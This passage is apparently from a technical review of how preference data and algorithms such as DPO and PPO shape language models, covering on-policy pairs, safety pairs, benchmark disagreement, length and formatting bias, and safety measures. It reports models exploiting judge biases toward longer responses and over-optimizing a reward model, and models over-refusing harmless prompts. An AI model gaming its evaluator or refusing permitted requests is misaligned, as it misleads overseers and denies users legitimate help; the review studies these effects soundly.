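- Mixed: on-policy pairs joined the off-policy set in such a number that each model contributed equally many responses.

They report that the average score after DPO was higher when the training set included on-policy pairs than when it was fully off-policy. They therefore kept 19,444 on-policy pairs in the final mixtures, about 7% of the pairs for the 8B model and 6% for the 70B model.

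"On-policy" has a much weaker meaning here than in PPO. Half the text in these pairs comes from other models, and the SFT model wrote its half before preference training began, so even that half comes from the current model only at the first update. Tang and colleagues' result with one response from the SFT model suggests that even this helps, because the first steps then act on text the model is likely to write. Lambert and colleagues' test also suggests a benefit, at a more realistic scale, but it doesn't show how much further the model would have improved with new responses throughout training.

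### When the model's own responses help

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, found that whether on-policy data works best depends on the model. They trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the preference pairs came from either UltraFeedback or the model itself, and they tested every combination of the two sources across the rounds. The same preference model, PairRM, labeled all the pairs. They scored the trained models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

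| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B, SFT only | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

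Llama did better when trained on its own responses in every comparison. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on its own responses raised its score by 12.7 points more than a second round on UltraFeedback, with the same loss and judge. An effect of this size could alone explain PPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the Tülu 2 experiments, though those used a different model.

Zephyr started from a much lower score and needed UltraFeedback first. Training on its own responses then added 12.5 points, while the opposite order left it 11 points lower. Phi-2 did better with UltraFeedback throughout, but its scores differ by at most about 2 points, so some or all of this could be noise.

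Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, a model needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, it needs good responses, and its own are now the better source. This is plausible because a weak model's responses to a prompt may all be poor in similar ways, so a judge would have little to distinguish. But if researchers assign a model to a stage according to which data worked better, no result could contradict the theory. To avoid this, the paper proposes a way to estimate whether the stored responses or the model's own are closer to what the reward model scores highly. The tests in the table cover one benchmark, which uses a judge model.

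*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, more strongly supports training on a model's own responses. DPO on pairs that EuroLLM-9B had written itself was better in 10 of 14 settings. On pairs from aya-3B, the gain over the baseline was at most 1.7 points, and often the score stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper concludes that the source of the responses, not their quality, causes the difference. The comparison doesn't establish this, since aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B and may also have written worse responses.

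### Safety pairs from one model or several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of building preference pairs for safety training in *More is Less*. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety examples, then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. In three versions of the pairs, the model being trained always wrote the rejected response. In others, a reward model chose the best and worst responses from a pool.

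They tested each model on 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The appendix also gives results from a keyword test that looks for stock refusal phrases. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the six models, so lower is safer.

| Pairs | GPT-4o rating | Keyword test |
|---|---|---|
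| Dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 63% |
| Best and worst from all 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs with human labels | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |

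Training on a model's own responses gave the safest result for all six models by GPT-4o's ratings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. On the keyword test, however, training on responses from the pool of 11 models did as well for Llama 3.1 and better for the other five. GPT-4o's ratings measure harm more directly, since a response can be harmless without a stock refusal. But with 100 requests per model, several of the differences between the two best methods are only two or three responses.

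The table shows a much larger gap between the first three rows and the rest. In those three, the author of a response determines its label, so DPO can learn to recognize the author instead of learning safety, the same risk as in Xu and colleagues' code pairs. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses nearly perfectly. The chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more when the model being trained wrote both.

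They then tried to remove the obvious differences from the pairs that used the dataset's chosen responses. Attack success was 51% originally, 49% with average lengths matched, 60% with the formatting cleaned up, and 53% with only pairs of equally relevant responses kept. This suggests the model was not relying mainly on any one of these differences to tell who wrote each response.

This could also be one reason Geng and colleagues saw jailbreak resistance drop when a larger model's response was always preferred to a smaller one's. The OLMo 3 pairs were built the same way, but safety rose slightly after training on them. In both cases, models other than the one being trained wrote both responses, so neither is a direct test of the explanation.

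The source of the pairs hardly affected general ability, as each model's average over five knowledge, common-sense and truthfulness benchmarks varied by at most 2 points. But on one of the five, TruthfulQA, all six models scored higher when trained with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones than when trained on their own responses, by 6 points on average. A developer who chose pairs for safety alone would give up some of that gain.

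### Random selection in online DPO

When the model writes its own pairs, the developer no longer chooses a dataset but can still choose which pairs to label. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether careful selection helps. They ran online DPO on four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, picking pairs either at random or by active selection, which first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

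Active selection did not consistently raise win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round. This held for judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already close enough to what it needs to learn that a random sample is informative. Their runs are all online, so they don't test whether selection would matter more with stored pairs.

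The judge had a larger effect than the selection method. With the weakest judge, models could win more than 90% of comparisons against the SFT model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Active selection helped in one unstable case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with this judge. Its average accuracy fell by 12.4 points under random selection and by 0.4 under active selection. The standard deviation under random selection was 14.1 points, and the researchers attribute the drop to individual runs that collapsed.

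## How benchmarks and response style change the answer

A model trained with a weak judge can beat its SFT model in most comparisons and still lose accuracy on standard benchmarks, so whether the run counts as a success depends on the measure used. Comparisons between data and algorithm likewise depend on the choice of benchmark, because each factor changes scores on some benchmarks much more than on others. Preference training also changes style, including the length and formatting of responses and how much they vary.

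### Agreement between chat and fixed-answer benchmarks

At each size, the models that Mahadik and colleagues trained with DPO differ only in learning rate and $\beta$, which makes them useful for testing whether benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. The researchers measured this agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks give identical orders, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed.

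Four of their benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating) are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares responses. The other seven have fixed answers or rules, and include GSM8K, TruthfulQA, IFEval and multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. For each group, the table shows the average correlation between two benchmarks, then the learning rate (in millionths) of the run with the best average score.

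| Qwen3 size | Agreement, chat | Agreement, fixed-answer | Best rate, chat | Best rate, fixed-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 4 | 8 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.4 | 4 |

Chat benchmarks mostly rank the models alike, but fixed-answer benchmarks hardly do. Some disagreement is expected because a math test and a common-sense test measure different skills. Noise could also lower the agreement, since each setting had only one training run, but it doesn't fully explain the spread in correlations. With 10 to 18 models per size, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 to 0.33, whereas those between the fixed-answer tests have one of 0.37 to 0.64. Some pairs of tests agree strongly and others put the models in nearly opposite orders, so settings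 that help on one skill can hurt on another.

For models with 4 billion parameters or more, the best learning rate for chat is 5 to 10 times lower than the best one for fixed-answer tests. Several of these rates lie at the edge of the tested range, so the true optima could be further apart. A team that tuned DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and then compared it with PPO on GSM8K would be using a version of DPO tuned for chat on a fixed-answer test.

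Chat benchmarks can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, score the same responses. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two judges' overall chat rankings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.98. For models with 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart. The high correlations rule out a quirk of one judge as the explanation for the larger models' rankings, but both judges could still favor long or heavily formatted answers.

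The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers trained on UltraFeedback, the two groups of benchmarks agreed almost equally well at 8 billion parameters, with averages of 0.57 for chat and 0.53 for fixed answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the chat benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.87 or more, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated with those three at between −0.42 and −0.17. A paper that reported only AlpacaEval 2 for that model would therefore have ranked its settings quite differently from one that reported Arena-Hard. Mahadik and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judging format may be the cause, because their AlpacaEval judge gives a single-token verdict with no written reasoning.

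### How averaging hides opposite changes

Mahadik and colleagues count IFEval as a fixed-answer test because a program checks the responses. Ivison and colleagues group it with AlpacaEval 1 and 2, which use a judge model, in their instruction-following category. This grouping is why PPO's average lead of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared in the category score.

On UltraFeedback, gains and losses on different benchmarks largely cancel. PPO scored 10.1 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.6 points higher on the category average, so its combined score on AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval must have been about 5 points lower than DPO's. The algorithm's effect would look large to someone who wants to please a judge model, but someone who needs the model to stay under a word limit might see no effect or a harmful one.

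The way a study averages its benchmarks also affects how much each one can matter. In the Tülu 2 average, AlpacaEval 2 is one of three tests in one of six categories, so its weight is one eighteenth. The 10.1-point gain therefore adds about 0.6 points to the overall average, where PPO leads by 1.2 points. The same gain would have counted for more under the equal weighting of 11 benchmarks that Mahadik and colleagues use for their overall score.

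### Training longer against the same reward model

The results also depend on the amount of optimization. Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run, which used the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, from the usual one pass over the prompts to three, with about 950 updates per pass.

| Benchmark | What happened over three passes |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Kept improving |
| IFEval | Best after about 500 updates (half a pass), then fell |
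| GSM8K | Best after one pass, then fell |
| MMLU | Stayed about the same |

A developer using only AlpacaEval 2 to decide when to stop would have trained for three passes or longer, while one using IFEval would have stopped after half a pass. The data, reward model and algorithm were the same throughout, so the measured effect of PPO depends on when training stops and which benchmark is used. The main comparison with DPO used PPO models after one full pass. If the 13B reward model behaved like the 70B one, those models were already past their best point on IFEval, which could account for part of PPO's weakness on that test.

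Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest with the weakest penalty the researchers tried, while GSM8K scores dropped. With the 13B reward model, the overall average also fell sharply.

Ivison and colleagues suspect that the training labels and the benchmark's judge are too similar. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings used to train the reward model, and it also judges AlpacaEval 2. Optimizing harder against the reward model brings the responses closer to what GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not they are more useful to a person.

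Datasets with GPT-4 labels have an advantage on benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge, which inflates the measured effect of the data as well as that of the algorithm. In the comparison of 14 datasets, the version of AlpacaFarm with GPT-4 labels scored 1.8 points higher in instruction following than the version with human labels, though it also had twice as many pairs. A fairer test would use a judge unrelated to the labeler. IFEval, GSM8K and the coding tests avoid the problem, which is one reason to give them weight even where they look less like real conversations.

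### How length-controlled scoring works

Judge models tend to favor longer responses. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their responses, so a model's win rate could be closely predicted from that count alone.

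AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled score comes from a regression on the judge's decisions, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma(a + b\,t_x + d_x)$$

Here $a$ stands for the model's general quality, $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, and $t_x$ is the difference in length between the two responses, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The coefficient $b$ measures how much the judge's decisions depend on length. After fitting the formula, the benchmark sets $t_x$ to zero and averages the predicted win rates to estimate how often the model would win if both responses were equally long.

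Suppose $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.8$, and $d_x = 0$, and the model's responses are usually longer, with $t_x = 0.76$. The model then wins 69% of comparisons. Removing the length term lowers the score to 55%, so length accounts for 14 of the 19 percentage points above 50%.

If one model's responses are longer than the baseline's by nearly the same amount on every prompt, the regression cannot reliably separate $a$ from $b$. A response can also be longer because it contains a useful extra step, and the length correction removes some of the credit for that step. It adjusts for other features a judge may like, such as headings, bullet points or a confident tone, only to the extent that they correlate with length.

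### Length after PPO

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of PPO's improvement comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on preference data from WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical questions and upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). PPO made responses longer on all three.

To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into groups of similar length, 20 tokens wide, and compared the reward before and after PPO within each group. They then ran PPO with a reward that depended on length alone:

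$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on how close a response's length is to a target $L$, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. A response of exactly 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the resulting responses with the SFT model's.

| Dataset | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, PPO | Reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO |
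|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the reward that PPO gained came from longer responses. Length explained all but 2% of the gain on WebGPT, but that estimate is shaky because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share not explained by length was still only 15%.

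The last two columns cast more doubt on the value of the learned reward models. A formula that ignores the prompt and the meaning of the response did as well as a reward model trained on thousands of human or synthetic preferences. If a reward model adds so little over this formula, the choice between two preference datasets can't matter much to PPO except through length.

But length alone does not explain the win rates. On WebGPT, length-only PPO wrote 118 tokens on average, while picking the longest of eight responses from the SFT model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from length-only PPO also lowered its win rate on all three datasets, to about 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the model can only write longer responses by making them more descriptive. If so, the judges were rewarding a change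 in content that the length formula caused indirectly.

#### Changing the pairs against changing PPO

The preference pairs in WebGPT, Stack and RLCD favor longer responses only mildly. A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models trained on these pairs are much more biased. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that, throughout training, the reward models had low confidence on most pairs. The pairs on which they became confident were largely ones where the longer response was preferred, and many of their confident mistakes came from picking the longer response when the shorter one was preferred.

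They then tried to reduce the length increase by changing PPO and by changing the preference data. For PPO, they raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length and skipped very long responses. For the data, they balanced the pairs so that the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, added artificial pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt, and trained the reward model only on pairs where an earlier version had low confidence. The next table shows the shortest average length reached with each kind of change. The figure in brackets is the win rate against standard PPO, so 50% means equal quality.

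| Dataset | Standard PPO | Changing PPO | Changing the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 230 | 120 (45%) | 139 (49%) |
| Stack | 257 | 249 (46%) | 148 (57%) |
| RLCD | 94 | 72 (44%) | 82 (44%) |

On Stack, changing the preference pairs shortened responses by 109 tokens, while changing PPO shortened them by only 8. The shorter responses also won more often than those of standard PPO, the only such case in the table. On WebGPT and RLCD, changing PPO had the larger effect on length, by 19 and 10 tokens. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the length bias, and their Stack results support this well. On the other two datasets, the bias was harder to remove by changing the pairs. Balancing the WebGPT pairs produced a reward model barely more accurate than chance, and PPO failed when trained with it. On RLCD, the reward still had a correlation of 0.62 with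 length after balancing.

These results come from small models and early reward models, so the shares may not apply to current ones. But the mechanism does not depend on model size. The reward model turns a slight preference in the labels into a strong one, and PPO then amplifies it as far as the KL penalty allows.

### Length after DPO

DPO has no reward model, but it lengthens responses too. Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and on a public dataset of Reddit post summaries. The chosen responses were on average only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer responses when the training pairs were the same.

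The preference data therefore seem to determine whether responses get longer or shorter, and the optimization seems to determine by how much. A 5% length difference within the pairs is too small for imitation to explain a doubling in length, and changing $\beta$ changes the length even when the pairs stay the same.

Park and colleagues counter the effect by subtracting a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the objective that DPO solves. Carrying this through the derivation gives length-regularized DPO, or R-DPO, with the loss

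$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the chosen response is 40 tokens longer, the extra term is 0.4. At the start of training, the model's implied probability of the labeler's choice is then 60%, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO, so the pair has a smaller gradient. If the chosen response is 40 tokens shorter, the implied probability is 40% and the gradient is larger. The loss therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the labeler picked the shorter response. This could equally be described as reweighting the data.

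R-DPO kept response lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. At the same $\beta$, it did not significantly change the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4. Its benefit was larger when lengths were matched. Models trained with ordinary DPO can also write short responses if $\beta$ is high, but then they learn little. R-DPO at a low $\beta$ matched the length of ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$ and won up to 20% more on HH-RLHF and 15% more on the summaries.

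Training time matters for DPO as it does for PPO. Within the first tenth of a pass over HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO was producing responses almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate had peaked. Further training only increased the length and the KL divergence. The win rate of the length-regularized run rose steadily for two passes and ended higher, with responses almost half as long. Others had taken the early peak as a sign that DPO converges quickly, but Park and colleagues think it came from the model exploiting GPT-4's bias toward longer responses. An evaluator that ignores length might have shown no peak.

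#### Where the extra length comes from

To find the cause, Park and colleagues scored responses with DPO's implicit reward. The reward was almost unrelated to length on responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on responses the trained model wrote. They conclude that DPO, like PPO, goes wrong on text outside its training data.

Part of that 30% to 46% may be an artifact of how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is a sum over tokens of how much more probable training has made each one. When the trained model generates the tokens, each adds a positive amount on average, because the model tends to produce tokens that training made more probable. Longer responses then have a larger sum even if the model has no preference for length. Length normalization would remove this effect. The doubling of response length is solid evidence that something goes wrong,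 but the correlation is weaker evidence about why.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO objective is itself sensitive to length, so the problem is in the algorithm. Models trained with its modified loss gave responses 10% to 40% shorter than those from existing methods and scored better, especially in reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that earlier losses used part of the training signal on length, though a paper that proposes a new loss is not a neutral source on the old one.

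Algorithms also differ from one another in length. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, PPO led to longer responses than DPO, and REINFORCE to the longest.

### Formatting and variety

The clearest evidence on formatting comes from a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues. They used DPO to train a model on pairs in which the preferred response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two, and the model went on to write 81. As with length, the pairs determined the direction of the change, and the optimization determined its size.

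The algorithm can also change the form of a response. For example, the Tülu 2 models trained with PPO wrote out their steps more often than those trained with DPO. This change in style may also raise scores, which makes it hard to separate style from ability. Neither experiment varied both the data and the algorithm to measure their effects on formatting, so they don't show which has the larger effect.

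Variety means how much a model's responses to one prompt differ from each other, and in theory preference training reduces it. The best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward. The three responses in the earlier example have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Two samples from the reference model are identical 38% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, they are identical 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the first response has 99% of the probability, and two samples are identical 98% of the time. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the loss of variety in this example depends on $\beta$, which is a setting of the algorithm.

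Preference data can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In summarization experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, synthetic preference pairs raised win rates but made the summaries much less varied. None of the common benchmarks measures variety, so a comparison based on win rates would show only the gain.

### Three ways to measure safety

Safety results depend on the choice of measure even more than helpfulness results do, because a model can fail in two opposite ways, by helping with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones.

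ToxiGen covers only one form of the first kind of failure. In the version that Ivison and colleagues used, the model receives 500 prompts per social group, written to elicit hateful text. The score is the percentage of responses that a classifier labels toxic, so a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score.

XSTest measures both whether a model refuses unsafe prompts and whether it answers safe ones. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each response was a refusal, and report the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused. Refusing everything gives 0.62 and refusing nothing gives 0. But models that behave quite differently can have similar scores. A model that refuses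 190 unsafe prompts and 30 safe ones scores 0.90, while one that refuses 160 unsafe prompts and no safe ones scores 0.89, although it answers 40 unsafe prompts and the first model answers 10.

The safety category in the Tülu 2 experiments is the average of ToxiGen and XSTest, and the starting model already scored 91.8. Its XSTest score was 85.3, which implies that about 98% of its ToxiGen responses were not toxic. Better training could raise the average very little, while bad preference pairs could lower it a lot, which favors data as the explanation for differences. For example, DPO training on Chatbot Arena lowered the average to 67.3, a combined loss of 49 points across the two tests. The average alone doesn't show whether the model wrote more hateful text, refused fewer dangerous requests, or both.

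A stronger reward model made little difference on XSTest either. In the best-of-16 test of the four reward models, scores ranged from 84.6 to 86.3, within about a point of the SFT model's. The same procedure added 14 to 22 points on GSM8K. Those reward models learned from general preference data, most of which has little to do with when to refuse.

The third measure, the pair of SafeRLHF scoring models that Xu and colleagues used, favors PPO. PPO trains against a reward model that learned from the same dataset's labels, so it would benefit from any quirks that model shares with the scoring models, whereas DPO never optimizes such a score directly. The harm score also does not penalize refusals, so when filtering the preference pairs made the PPO model refuse too often, only the helpfulness score got worse. XSTest would have counted some of those refusals as safety failures.

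Two measures of the same kind of failure can disagree. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of building safety preference pairs, GPT-4o's ratings disagreed with a search for stock refusal phrases. A phrase search rewards particular wording, so it measures style as much as safety.

### Which factor moved each outcome more

The table takes each outcome from the experiment that comes closest to varying both factors. "Algorithm" includes its settings.

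| Outcome | Factor with the larger effect | Study | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, average of three tests | Data | Ivison and colleagues | Opposite changes on AlpacaEval 2 and the other tests cancel out |
| AlpacaEval 2 alone | About even | Fan and colleagues | Depends on which DPO variants are included |
| Truthfulness | Data | Ivison and colleagues | One dataset, UltraFeedback, did best by far under PPO |
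| Safety on ToxiGen and XSTest | Data | Ivison and colleagues | Almost entirely due to Chatbot Arena |
| Safety by SafeRLHF's scoring models | Algorithm | Xu and colleagues | The measure resembles what PPO optimizes |
| Math and reasoning | Data, narrowly | Ivison and colleagues | A large reward model gives PPO a much bigger lead in math |
| Short programs | About even | Ivison and colleagues | DPO's settings were tuned on other datasets |
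| Competitive programming | Algorithm | Xu and colleagues | An untuned PPO did worse than DPO |
| Factual knowledge | Neither | Ivison and colleagues | Scores differ by about one point |
| Length after PPO | Data on Stack, algorithm on WebGPT and RLCD | Singhal and colleagues | Small models from 2023 |
| Length after DPO | Algorithm | Park and colleagues | The pairs still determine the direction |
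| Number of headings | Data for the direction, algorithm for the amount | Geng and colleagues | A toy task, with DPO only |
| Variety of responses | Data | Karouzos and colleagues | One task, and theory also predicts an effect of $\beta$ |
| Balance between chat and fixed-answer scores | Algorithm | Mahadik and colleagues | They varied the settings of DPO and only two datasets |
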